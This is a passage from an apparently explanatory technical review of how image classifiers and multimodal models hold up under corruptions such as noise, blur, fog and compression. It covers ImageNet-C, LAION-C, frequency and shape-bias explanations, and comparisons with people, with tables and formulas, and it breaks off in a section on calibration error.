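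x′(u) = (1/N) Σ x(u + v), summed over all offsets v with |v| ≤ r

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 10, a weight of 37 becomes 40 and a weight of 4 becomes 0. The steps are usually larger for finer patterns, so fine detail disappears first. Strong compression also makes the borders between blocks visible.

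Noise disturbs a network by adding features that the scene doesn't contain, and blur does so by weakening the real ones. Suppose an edge-detecting kernel subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, giving 0 on a blank wall and 1 at a sharp edge between black and white. Noise with σ = 0.1 makes neighbouring pixels on the wall differ by about 0.14, so the kernel responds weakly all over it. Blurring the image by averaging over five pixels in a row spreads the sharp edge into five steps of 0.2, so the strongest response there falls from 1 to 0.2.

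### Smaller images and smaller changes

CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10's test images. Networks for such small images take much less computation to train, so the set is convenient for experiments on what causes the errors. MNIST-C, which Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer released in 2019, contains 15 alterations of handwritten digits. Some are rotations, shears and changes of scale, and others draw a zigzag or a dotted line over the digit, so its average score combines the effects of corruption, affine transformations and partial covering.

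Hendrycks and Dietterich measure flip probability on ImageNet-P, a set of image sequences. Each sequence has more than 30 frames and is one of ten types: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow, brightness, sliding, rotation, tilt and scaling.

A ResNet-18's predicted label changed in 15.6% of the steps in the scaling sequences. For ResNet-50, the published flip rates work out at about 14% for Gaussian noise, 11% for scaling and 5% for sliding by one pixel. The 5% is close to the 6% that Azulay and Weiss measured for one version of ResNet-50 when they moved the cropping window.

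### What the networks of 2019 lost

The table shows accuracy for each corruption, averaged over the five severities and calculated from the published corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates. The last column is for a ResNet-50 from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), trained on both ordinary images and copies repainted in the styles of various paintings.

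| Corruption | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, also trained on repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | 11% | 29% | 41% |
| Shot noise | 11% | 27% | 40% |
| Impulse noise | 8% | 24% | 37% |
| Defocus blur | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| Frosted glass blur | 17% | 27% | 32% |
| Motion blur | 21% | 39% | 45% |
| Zoom blur | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| Snow | 13% | 33% | 41% |
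| Frost | 17% | 38% | 42% |
| Fog | 18% | 46% | 47% |
| Brightness | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| Contrast | 15% | 39% | 43% |
| Elastic distortion | 35% | 45% | 49% |
| Pixelation | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| JPEG compression | 39% | 53% | 58% |

Noise does the most damage to the ordinary ResNet-50 and brightness by far the least. These differences partly reflect how strong Hendrycks and Dietterich made each corruption, so the table doesn't show that noise is inherently worse than fog.

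Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet classifies 21% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classifies 39%. But compared with their accuracy on clean images, AlexNet drops 35 points and ResNet-50 drops 37, which is consistent with ResNet-50's slightly worse relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

This did not hold for every network tested. ResNeXt-101, a large variant of ResNet, had a relative mCE of 80.1%, meaning corruption added about a fifth fewer errors than it did for AlexNet. DenseNet-161, which passes each layer's features to many later layers, had 84.6%. Larger versions of both designs did better than smaller ones.

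Details of the software can matter as much as the choice of network. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied 12 of the corruptions in memory instead of using the saved JPEG files. Their ResNet-50 was right 50.9% of the time, while the table above gives an average of about 40% for the same 12, so scores from the two versions of the test aren't comparable. The extra compression from saving the files is a likely cause, but accuracy on the JPEG corruption itself was also 13 points higher, so there were probably other differences too.

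### Scores since then

By 2026, networks trained on ImageNet were making roughly half as many errors on ImageNet-C as AlexNet. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 76.7% for a ResNet-50 with the original training and 66.5% for one with a modern training recipe, which includes stronger data augmentation. ConvNeXt-base, also trained with a modern recipe, had an mCE of 53.6%.

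Better clean accuracy no longer explains most of the gain. If ConvNeXt's corruption error is fairly even across the 15 types, its mCE of 53.6% means it misclassifies about 42% of corrupted images. Its clean error is 16%, so corruption adds about 26 percentage points, compared with 37 for the original ResNet-50.

Yang and colleagues lowered ConvNeXt's mCE further, to 50.7%, with a method that acts early in training. It compares how kernels near the input respond to clean and corrupted images, and keeps the half whose responses change less. It then replaces the other half with rearranged copies of the kept kernels, such as mirrored copies or copies with shuffled channels. Accuracy on clean images fell from 84.0% to 82.9%.

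### Fine detail and broad patterns

One explanation for the losses in accuracy involves spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, which look like stripes of different widths. Broad stripes have a low frequency and carry the overall layout of light and dark, while fine stripes have a high frequency and carry sharp edges and surface detail.

Yin and colleagues showed that fine detail alone contains a lot of information about the class. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures containing only the highest frequencies, and the networks reached more than 50% accuracy even though the pictures looked almost blank to people. Ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from relying on such detail, which noise can easily obscure and blur can remove.

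To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, they drew a Fourier heat map:

1. Choose one wave pattern U, defined by its horizontal and vertical frequency.
2. Add it to each test image at a fixed strength v, with a random sign, so that x′ = x ± v·U.
3. Measure the error rate, and use it to colour the cell for that pair of frequencies. The lowest frequencies go in the centre of the map.
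4. Repeat for the other waves.

The CIFAR-10 tests used v = 4, which changes a typical pixel in a 32 by 32 image by about an eighth of the brightness range. The ordinary network had high error rates everywhere except near the centre of the map. A network trained on images with Gaussian noise was much more robust to high frequencies, but less robust to the lowest ones.

If a corruption's frequency determines its effect, a network that depends less on fine detail should do better on noise and blur and worse on corruptions that mostly alter broad patterns. Yin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with four versions of ResNet-50: one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images, one with a filter in front that removed fine detail from every image, and one with a filter that removed the broadest patterns.

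| | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Fine detail removed | Broadest patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Pixelation | 58.3% | 61.7% | 67.9% | 52.4% |
| JPEG compression | 66.3% | 70.0% | 56.9% | 63.9% |
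| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Most of the results in the table fit this explanation. Removing fine detail raises accuracy on blurred images by 8 to 18 points but lowers accuracy on clean images. Removing the broadest patterns does the reverse, and helps with fog and contrast changes.

The formula for contrast shows why it belongs with the low frequencies. If m is the picture's average brightness and k is less than 1,

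x′ = m + k(x − m), so x′ − x = (k − 1)(x − m)

The change is a faint negative of the picture, so it has the same mix of frequencies, which are mostly low in natural pictures.

Low contrast also reduces the difference between pixels at every edge, and a network trained on noise may have learned to ignore small differences. That could explain its lower accuracy on low-contrast images without involving frequency. It can't be the whole explanation, because the network with fine detail removed also lost about 10 points on contrast, and it was never trained on noise.

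Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on every picture before classification, which raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect the program stripped subtle detail from images that had no noise.

### Where frequency fails as a predictor

Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies fails most clearly for fog. Yin and colleagues made random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate in fog. At the highest severity it scored 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network.

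Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because most of the information in natural images is in the low ones. Another likely reason is that the average strength at each frequency doesn't capture how the waves line up. Two changes can have the same average strengths and still look quite different, as fog and random blotches do.

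JPEG compression also fits this explanation poorly. On compressed ImageNet images, the network that never receives fine detail scored 9 points below the ordinary network, compared with 5 points below on clean images. JPEG mainly damages fine detail, so that network should have coped well.

Modas describes classifiers as more sensitive to small perturbations at low frequencies than at high ones, the opposite of what the heat maps show. Both findings can be true if they concern different perturbations. A heat map measures the effect of one wave with a fixed strength and a random sign, whereas an attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the label and may find it most easily among the frequencies the network uses most.

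### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, which corruptions easily destroy, while people rely on shape. Their main evidence comes from cue-conflict images, in which software combines the outlines of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images from 16 classes, using only objects and textures that all four tested networks recognised when shown separately.

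Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network's answers match the shape in 20 images, the texture in 60 and neither in 20, its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60) = 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. The choice of images may exaggerate this gap. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that texture covers far more of these images than shape does, because it also fills the background. ResNet-50 chose the texture less often when the background was closer to white.

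Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole ImageNet training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained only on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Another, trained on both repainted and ordinary images, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 69.3%, compared with 76.7% for one trained only on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues took this as evidence that a shape-based representation is more robust.

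The network trained only on repainted images gives weaker support. Its mCE was 77.3%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's. It did better on noise but worse on defocus, motion and zoom blur, brightness and JPEG compression. The blur results are especially hard to square with an explanation based on shape, because blur removes texture but leaves the general shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network learned to depend on sharp edges.

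Low clean accuracy accounts for some of this robustness. The network classified only 60% of clean images and about 39% of corrupted ones correctly, a drop of 21 points compared with 37 for the ordinary network. It was much more robust by that measure, but it was no more accurate on corrupted images.

AlexNet's results are also hard to reconcile with the texture explanation. Its shape bias was almost twice ResNet-50's, yet corruption lowered its accuracy by nearly as many points.

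### Does more shape bias make a network more robust?

Repainting images removes their usual texture and also gives the network far more varied training images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by also training on edge maps, which are line drawings with no texture. They used a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. Every network had about 87% accuracy on clean images, and all except the first in the table were trained on both ordinary and altered images.

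| Altered training images | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted images | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with ordinary images | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps increased shape answers more than training on repainted images did, but accuracy on corrupted images fell. The most robust network gave the fewest shape answers of all the networks trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Their experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison because it changes shape bias without adding the varied styles.

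They also found that an ordinary network already computes many of the features it needs to classify corrupted images. They froze its kernels and trained only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature map, using images with the corruption being tested. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%. This suggests that much of the loss comes from how the network weights its features, although 77% isn't a fair robustness score because the network trained on the blur.

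To find where features become unreliable, Yang and colleagues divided the change in each feature of a ResNet-18 by the change in the image. They found fewer stable features in deeper layers. They then switched off half of the channels in the first stage. Networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy under corruption than networks that kept the less stable half, so instability near the input affects the final prediction.

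In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested both explanations on 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Networks with a stronger shape bias were not reliably more accurate on corrupted and other difficult images. Across all 48 networks, those better at classifying images without fine detail were not reliably more accurate either.

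Unexpectedly, networks that could classify some images from fine detail alone tended to be more robust. The benefit levelled off quickly, and even the best of these networks recognised only 9% of images reduced to fine detail, on average. Relying heavily on fine detail is risky because of noise and blur, but a network that ignores it also does worse. Similarly, in Yin and colleagues' table, the network without fine detail did badly in fog.

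### Corruptions unlike the original fifteen

An explanation or method that works on 15 corruptions may not work on others. ImageNet-C-bar tests whether robustness gains extend to ten new ones. This check matters most for networks trained on altered images. Gavrikov and Keuper describe the new corruptions as similar in concept to the originals but different in appearance. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) lists them: blue noise, brown noise, plasma noise, Perlin noise, a checkerboard, concentric waves, waves of a single frequency, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and the rippling distortion of light refracted through water. Few of these would occur in an ordinary photograph.

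ImageNet-3DCC makes corruptions more realistic by using the depth of the scene. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud that covers near and distant objects alike. Real fog hides distant objects more, and the usual formula for it is

x′(u) = t(u)·x(u) + (1 − t(u))·L, with t(u) = exp(−b·d(u))

where d(u) is the distance to whatever pixel u shows, b is the density of the fog and L is its brightness. If half of the light from a tree at 20 metres gets through, only a quarter gets through from a tree at 40 metres. Depth also makes it possible to blur the background while the foreground stays sharp. ImageNet photographs come without distances, so a separate network has to estimate them. The set, which Kar and colleagues introduced in 2022, has 12 corruptions.

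Yang and colleagues give mCE scores on all three sets. Their fourth set applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to a newer collection of photographs.

| | ImageNet-C | Same corruptions, new photographs | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-50 with their method | 72.4% | 79.2% | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
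| ConvNeXt-base with their method | 50.7% | 61.2% | 50.1% | 51.8% |

ConvNeXt beats ResNet-50 by a wide margin on every set, so its advantage isn't specific to the original corruptions. Yang and colleagues' method lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 3.9 on new photographs with the same corruptions, but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar and 1.9 on ImageNet-3DCC. Most of its gain for ResNet-50 therefore depends on the type of corruption. For ConvNeXt, the method's gain is as large on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C.

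### Sorting corruptions by their cause

ImageNet-C's four groups of corruptions are a poor guide to how a network will respond. Contrast and pixelation are both in the "digital" group, but when Yin and colleagues removed fine detail, their network's accuracy fell by 10 points on contrast and rose by 10 on pixelation.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each degradation by the stage at which it arises and by its main visible effect. The stages are the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing and compression of the image, and its transfer through the rest of the system. The effects include noise, blur, colour shifts and obstructions. Grouping the combinations of stage and effect gives twelve categories.

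This scheme distinguishes blur by its cause, such as an out-of-focus lens or smoothing by a camera's software. The lens blurs objects according to their distance, while the software often smooths the whole picture evenly. A network that handles one kind of blur may fail on the other. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some degradations have mixed causes and that classifying them is a matter of convention.

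A classifier receives only pixels, so the cause of a corruption can affect its answer only by changing those pixels. The visible effect and its spatial pattern should therefore be more useful than the cause for predicting errors. Knowing the cause is more helpful for choosing tests for a particular camera, because it indicates which corruptions are likely and how strong they may become.

Becker and colleagues also measure how strong each severity level is, by comparing the degraded image with the original. One of their three measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For brightness values from 0 to 1,

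PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A typical pixel error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels, and an error of 0.05 gives 26. The other two measures compare local structure and the features that a trained network extracts.

Becker and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's severity levels are unevenly spaced, and that for some corruptions the measured damage doesn't rise steadily with severity. This spacing affects every score, because corruption error adds up the errors at all five levels. "Gaussian blur" at severity 3 also differs between ImageNet-C's software and a collection designed for research on perceived image quality. Becker and colleagues leave the original levels unchanged and report their measurements beside them. They have applied this scheme to 59 degradations, but they tested it on object detectors, which locate objects as well as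 name them, rather than on image classifiers.

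## Are corruption tests still a test for models trained on web images?

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are largely missing from ImageNet's training photographs, but they do appear in images on the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. A model trained on such a collection may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen many similar images, rather than because it can handle unfamiliar corruptions.

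The reason for a model's high score matters if we use the score to predict how the model will handle some other, unforeseen change, though not if we only need to classify blurred photographs. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) found that networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did extremely badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, didn't even make them robust to a different kind of noise.

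### Removing the most similar training images

CLIP is far better at recognising sketches than networks trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether this is because its training set contains near-copies of the test images. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the angle between their CLIP feature vectors a and b:

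s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

CLIP was right on 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and on up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training set. This doesn't prove that the similar images cause the higher accuracy, because objects that are easy to recognise may also be the ones people draw most often. So the researchers deleted the similar images and trained CLIP again:

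1. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was.
3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6, every web image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 is removed. The remaining web images are then no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

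This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%, based on the usual trend for such networks, so CLIP kept about 31 points of its 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's success, and that CLIP learns more general features from a large and varied collection of images.

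### Removing a whole style

Deleting the images closest to a sketch of a dog leaves plenty of sketches of other things, from which a model can still learn what drawings look like. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed images by style instead. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and the like) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection. According to these classifiers, at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

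They then trained CLIP on three collections of 57 million images each. The test sets contained only images of the stated style.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but no less accurate on photographs. The loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs alone don't seem to close the gap.

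The two measurements are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier conclusion. CLIP can classify a test sketch without a near-copy of it in the training data, but only if that data includes many other sketches. The second experiment undermines the claim that CLIP generalises to styles absent from its training data.

Neither experiment tested noise or blur. CLIP's robustness to blur probably also depends on blurred training images, but testing this directly would require removing them all. That is harder than removing drawings, because there is no clear line between a slightly soft photograph and a blurred one.

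### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach with LAION-C. They left the training data alone and designed distortions that web images are unlikely to contain:

- **Mosaic:** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines:** redraws the picture as short coloured line segments.
- **Glitch:** moves random regions sideways and shifts the colour channels against each other.
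- **Luminance checkerboard:** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- **Geometric shapes:** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers:** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The last two effectively test occlusion, because they hide more than 60% of the object at the lowest strength and more than 90% at the highest.

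The benchmark has 273 photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Each photograph appears with every distortion at five strengths, for a total of about 131,000 pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and also showed some of the pictures to 19 people. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would score about 6%.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
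|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-L | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| ViT-H | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 53.0% | 53.4% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 52.2% | 20.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 50.2% |
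| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |
| ViT-H, trained on the distortions | 80.6% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 87.7% |

The EVA models are large transformers that learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which may help them with stickers and shapes. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, scores close to chance on stickers.

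### Is a hard test a new test?

Li and colleagues count LAION-C's difficulty as evidence that its distortions are new to web-trained models. This is weak evidence by itself, since a picture can also be hard because the distortion leaves little of the object visible. They also set the highest distortion strengths to bring accuracy down to chance level, so the low scores partly reflect that choice.

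Their fine-tuning check is more informative than the low scores, although they ran it only to show that the images are solvable. Training on the distortions raised ViT-H's average accuracy from 57.3% to 87.7%, so about 30 points of its loss came from unfamiliarity rather than missing information. The clearest case is vertical lines, where accuracy at the highest strength rose from 19% to 90%, so a network trained on the distortion could still recognise nearly all the pictures. For the checkerboard, training added only 10 points on average, so ViT-H either generalised well to it or had already seen something like it.

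The sticker result is less certain. The table shows a gain of about 43 points, but the paper's accuracies at each strength average about 45% before training and 61% after, a gain of only 16 points. At the highest strength, even the trained network got only 14% right.

As further evidence, Li and colleagues measured how far the benchmarks' image features are from those of LAION, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of two sets of features:

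FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the two collections' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If a feature has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in one collection, and an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the other, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. The distance from the web images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

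This supports their claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but a distance between whole collections can't show that a distortion is absent from the web images. If one web image in a thousand were a photomosaic, LAION-400M would contain 400,000 of them. A model could learn a lot from these images even though they would hardly affect the average. Heavily damaged pictures may also have unusual features because the object is no longer visible, so the distance may again partly measure difficulty.

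The remaining piece of evidence, a keyword search, shows directly that ImageNet-C's corruptions are common online. I would like to see the same search for LAION-C's distortions, because photomosaics and glitch art are also on the web. I think LAION-C is clearly newer to these models than ImageNet-C, but how new probably varies by distortion.

ImageNet-C still gives some indication of which model is more robust, even if its scores overestimate how well a model will do on unfamiliar distortions. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

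### People and machines since 2018

People did much better than three convolutional networks in Geirhos's 2018 experiments, which collected 83,000 human answers on twelve kinds of degraded image. People were more robust to nearly every kind. In 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reported a larger comparison, with 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered image, which Klein and colleagues later reanalysed. By then the best models had narrowed the gap, and a transformer trained with CLIP's method made the most human-like errors.

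Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data with a common scale for the strength of different distortions. They measured how much each one lowered people's accuracy:

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d and l_u are people's average log-odds of a correct answer on distorted and undistorted images, and s_u is the spread between people on undistorted images. If people are right 95% of the time on clear images and 80% on blurred ones, and the spread is 0.5, then Δ = (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5 = −3.1. Models usually beat people on clear and very lightly distorted images, but people often still did better under strong blur.

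The best models have caught up with people on LAION-C. Nineteen people each classified 600 pictures. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. EVA02-L beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. Some people still did slightly better on mosaics, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

The "best person" varies by distortion, and only about six people saw each one. A larger group would probably have produced higher best scores, but is unlikely to have closed a gap of 30 or 40 points on the checkerboard and the shapes.

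Li and colleagues suspect that models use the background visible between the stickers, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that the models recognize the hidden object better. In most photographs, a patch of water is good evidence for a boat, but that cue is missing when the boat is parked in a driveway.

Undistorted photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings provide similar evidence. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), 25 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, chose among ten classes, and were right 92% of the time. CoCa, a model trained on images and text, did about as well, while all the convolutional networks did worse.

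### What do different mistakes mean?

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, point out that predicting people's answers to individual images is a much stricter test than matching their overall accuracy. On LAION-C, the error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, though the chart's caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues note that this is about the range found for older models in 2021. Models have become much more accurate since then, but their mistakes haven't become much more like people's.

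Klein and colleagues interpret κ, for two equally accurate observers, as the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

Suppose a person and a model each classify 70% of images correctly and κ is 0.3. They are then both wrong on 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.09 ≈ 15% of images, compared with 30% if they always failed together. At least one is right on the other 85%, so when a person and a model are equally accurate, each one's answers can be used to correct many of the other's mistakes, provided there is some way to tell which is right.

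It's harder to conclude from a low κ that the model recognises objects differently from people, partly because unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. Across all the distortions combined, ResNet-50's accuracy of 20% and the average person's 47% keep their κ below about 0.44. A model also can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with one another, and LAION-C can't be used to measure that agreement because each picture received only one human answer.

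The 2021 data allow that check, and in them people agreed more with one another than with the models. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, came closest to people overall. Convolutional networks were more human-like than transformers on moderately difficult images but less so on very difficult ones. The higher agreement among people may be partly an artefact, because Klein and colleagues show that people's accuracies are also closer to each other's, which allows a higher κ.

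### Multimodal models on corrupted images

Tests of multimodal models usually consist of questions about images, and a model can often answer them without seeing the images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a language model with an added vision component, correctly answered 62.9% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, with the images and 41.9% without them. Even a corruption that destroyed every image would therefore lower its score by only about 21 percentage points.

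Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, correct for this by dividing the loss by the benefit of having the image at all:

RCE = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

If some corruption lowered GLM-5.3's score to 55%, it would lose only 8 points, but that is 38% of everything the images contribute.

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models from four families with 133 kinds and strengths of alteration. In their main comparison of nine models, having the images raised scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, a test of general visual skills, but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. On average, the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with altered images than with clean ones. This result reflects the questions more than the model's visual ability, so the MMBench results are more useful.

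Most mild changes cost a model one point or less on MMBench. The larger average losses were very uneven:

| Change | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Flipping upside down | 10.3 |

Strong resampling caused the largest losses, up to 34 points, and strong elastic distortion was nearly as harmful. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models tolerate changes in brightness, noise and compression much better than changes in the arrangement of pixels. They suggest that rearranging pixels disturbs the patches into which the models' vision transformers divide an image.

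Not all of the 6.9 points lost to mirroring reflect model errors, because flipping a picture can change the correct answer to a question about what is on the left, or make a sign unreadable. The frosted-glass blur sometimes did more harm at the mild setting than at the stronger ones. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that visible damage is a poor guide to difficulty, but the mild setting may be stronger than intended. Noise isn't always harmless, since the strongest shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1.

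Other tests from 2026 also found that classic corruptions have small effects. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), an unmodified model answered between 55% and 61% of questions about pictures correctly at every strength of blur, noise, JPEG compression and wrong exposure. Its accuracy fell from 59.3% under the weakest blur to 55.3% under the strongest, but rose with the severity of overexposure, from 56.8% to 60.5%. Corruptions at these strengths evidently remove little of the information the model needs to answer these questions.

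A more accurate model isn't necessarily more robust. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test, with 14 corruptions and seven sets of questions, that found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. *BRUCE* (2026), which uses science questions with increasingly corrupted images, describes GPT-4.1 as capable but fragile in chemistry. But its accuracy on the clean chemistry questions was only 21.7%, so corruption could not lower it much.

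Saxena and colleagues used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and much stronger multimodal models now exist. The stronger models' scores may drop less, but a fair comparison would again require each model's score without the image, because a model with more knowledge can also guess more answers from the question alone.

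## Does a classifier's confidence fall when it is wrong?

A drop in accuracy does less harm if the classifier's confidence drops with it, because a user can then set the low-confidence images aside. "Confidence" here means the highest softmax probability. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence.

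The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n_b of the N images fall into bin b. Here is an invented test with 100 images and three bins.

| Bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
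| Below 65% | 20 | 55% | 55% |
| 65% to 85% | 30 | 75% | 70% |
| Above 85% | 50 | 95% | 80% |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 9 percentage points, all of it overconfidence.

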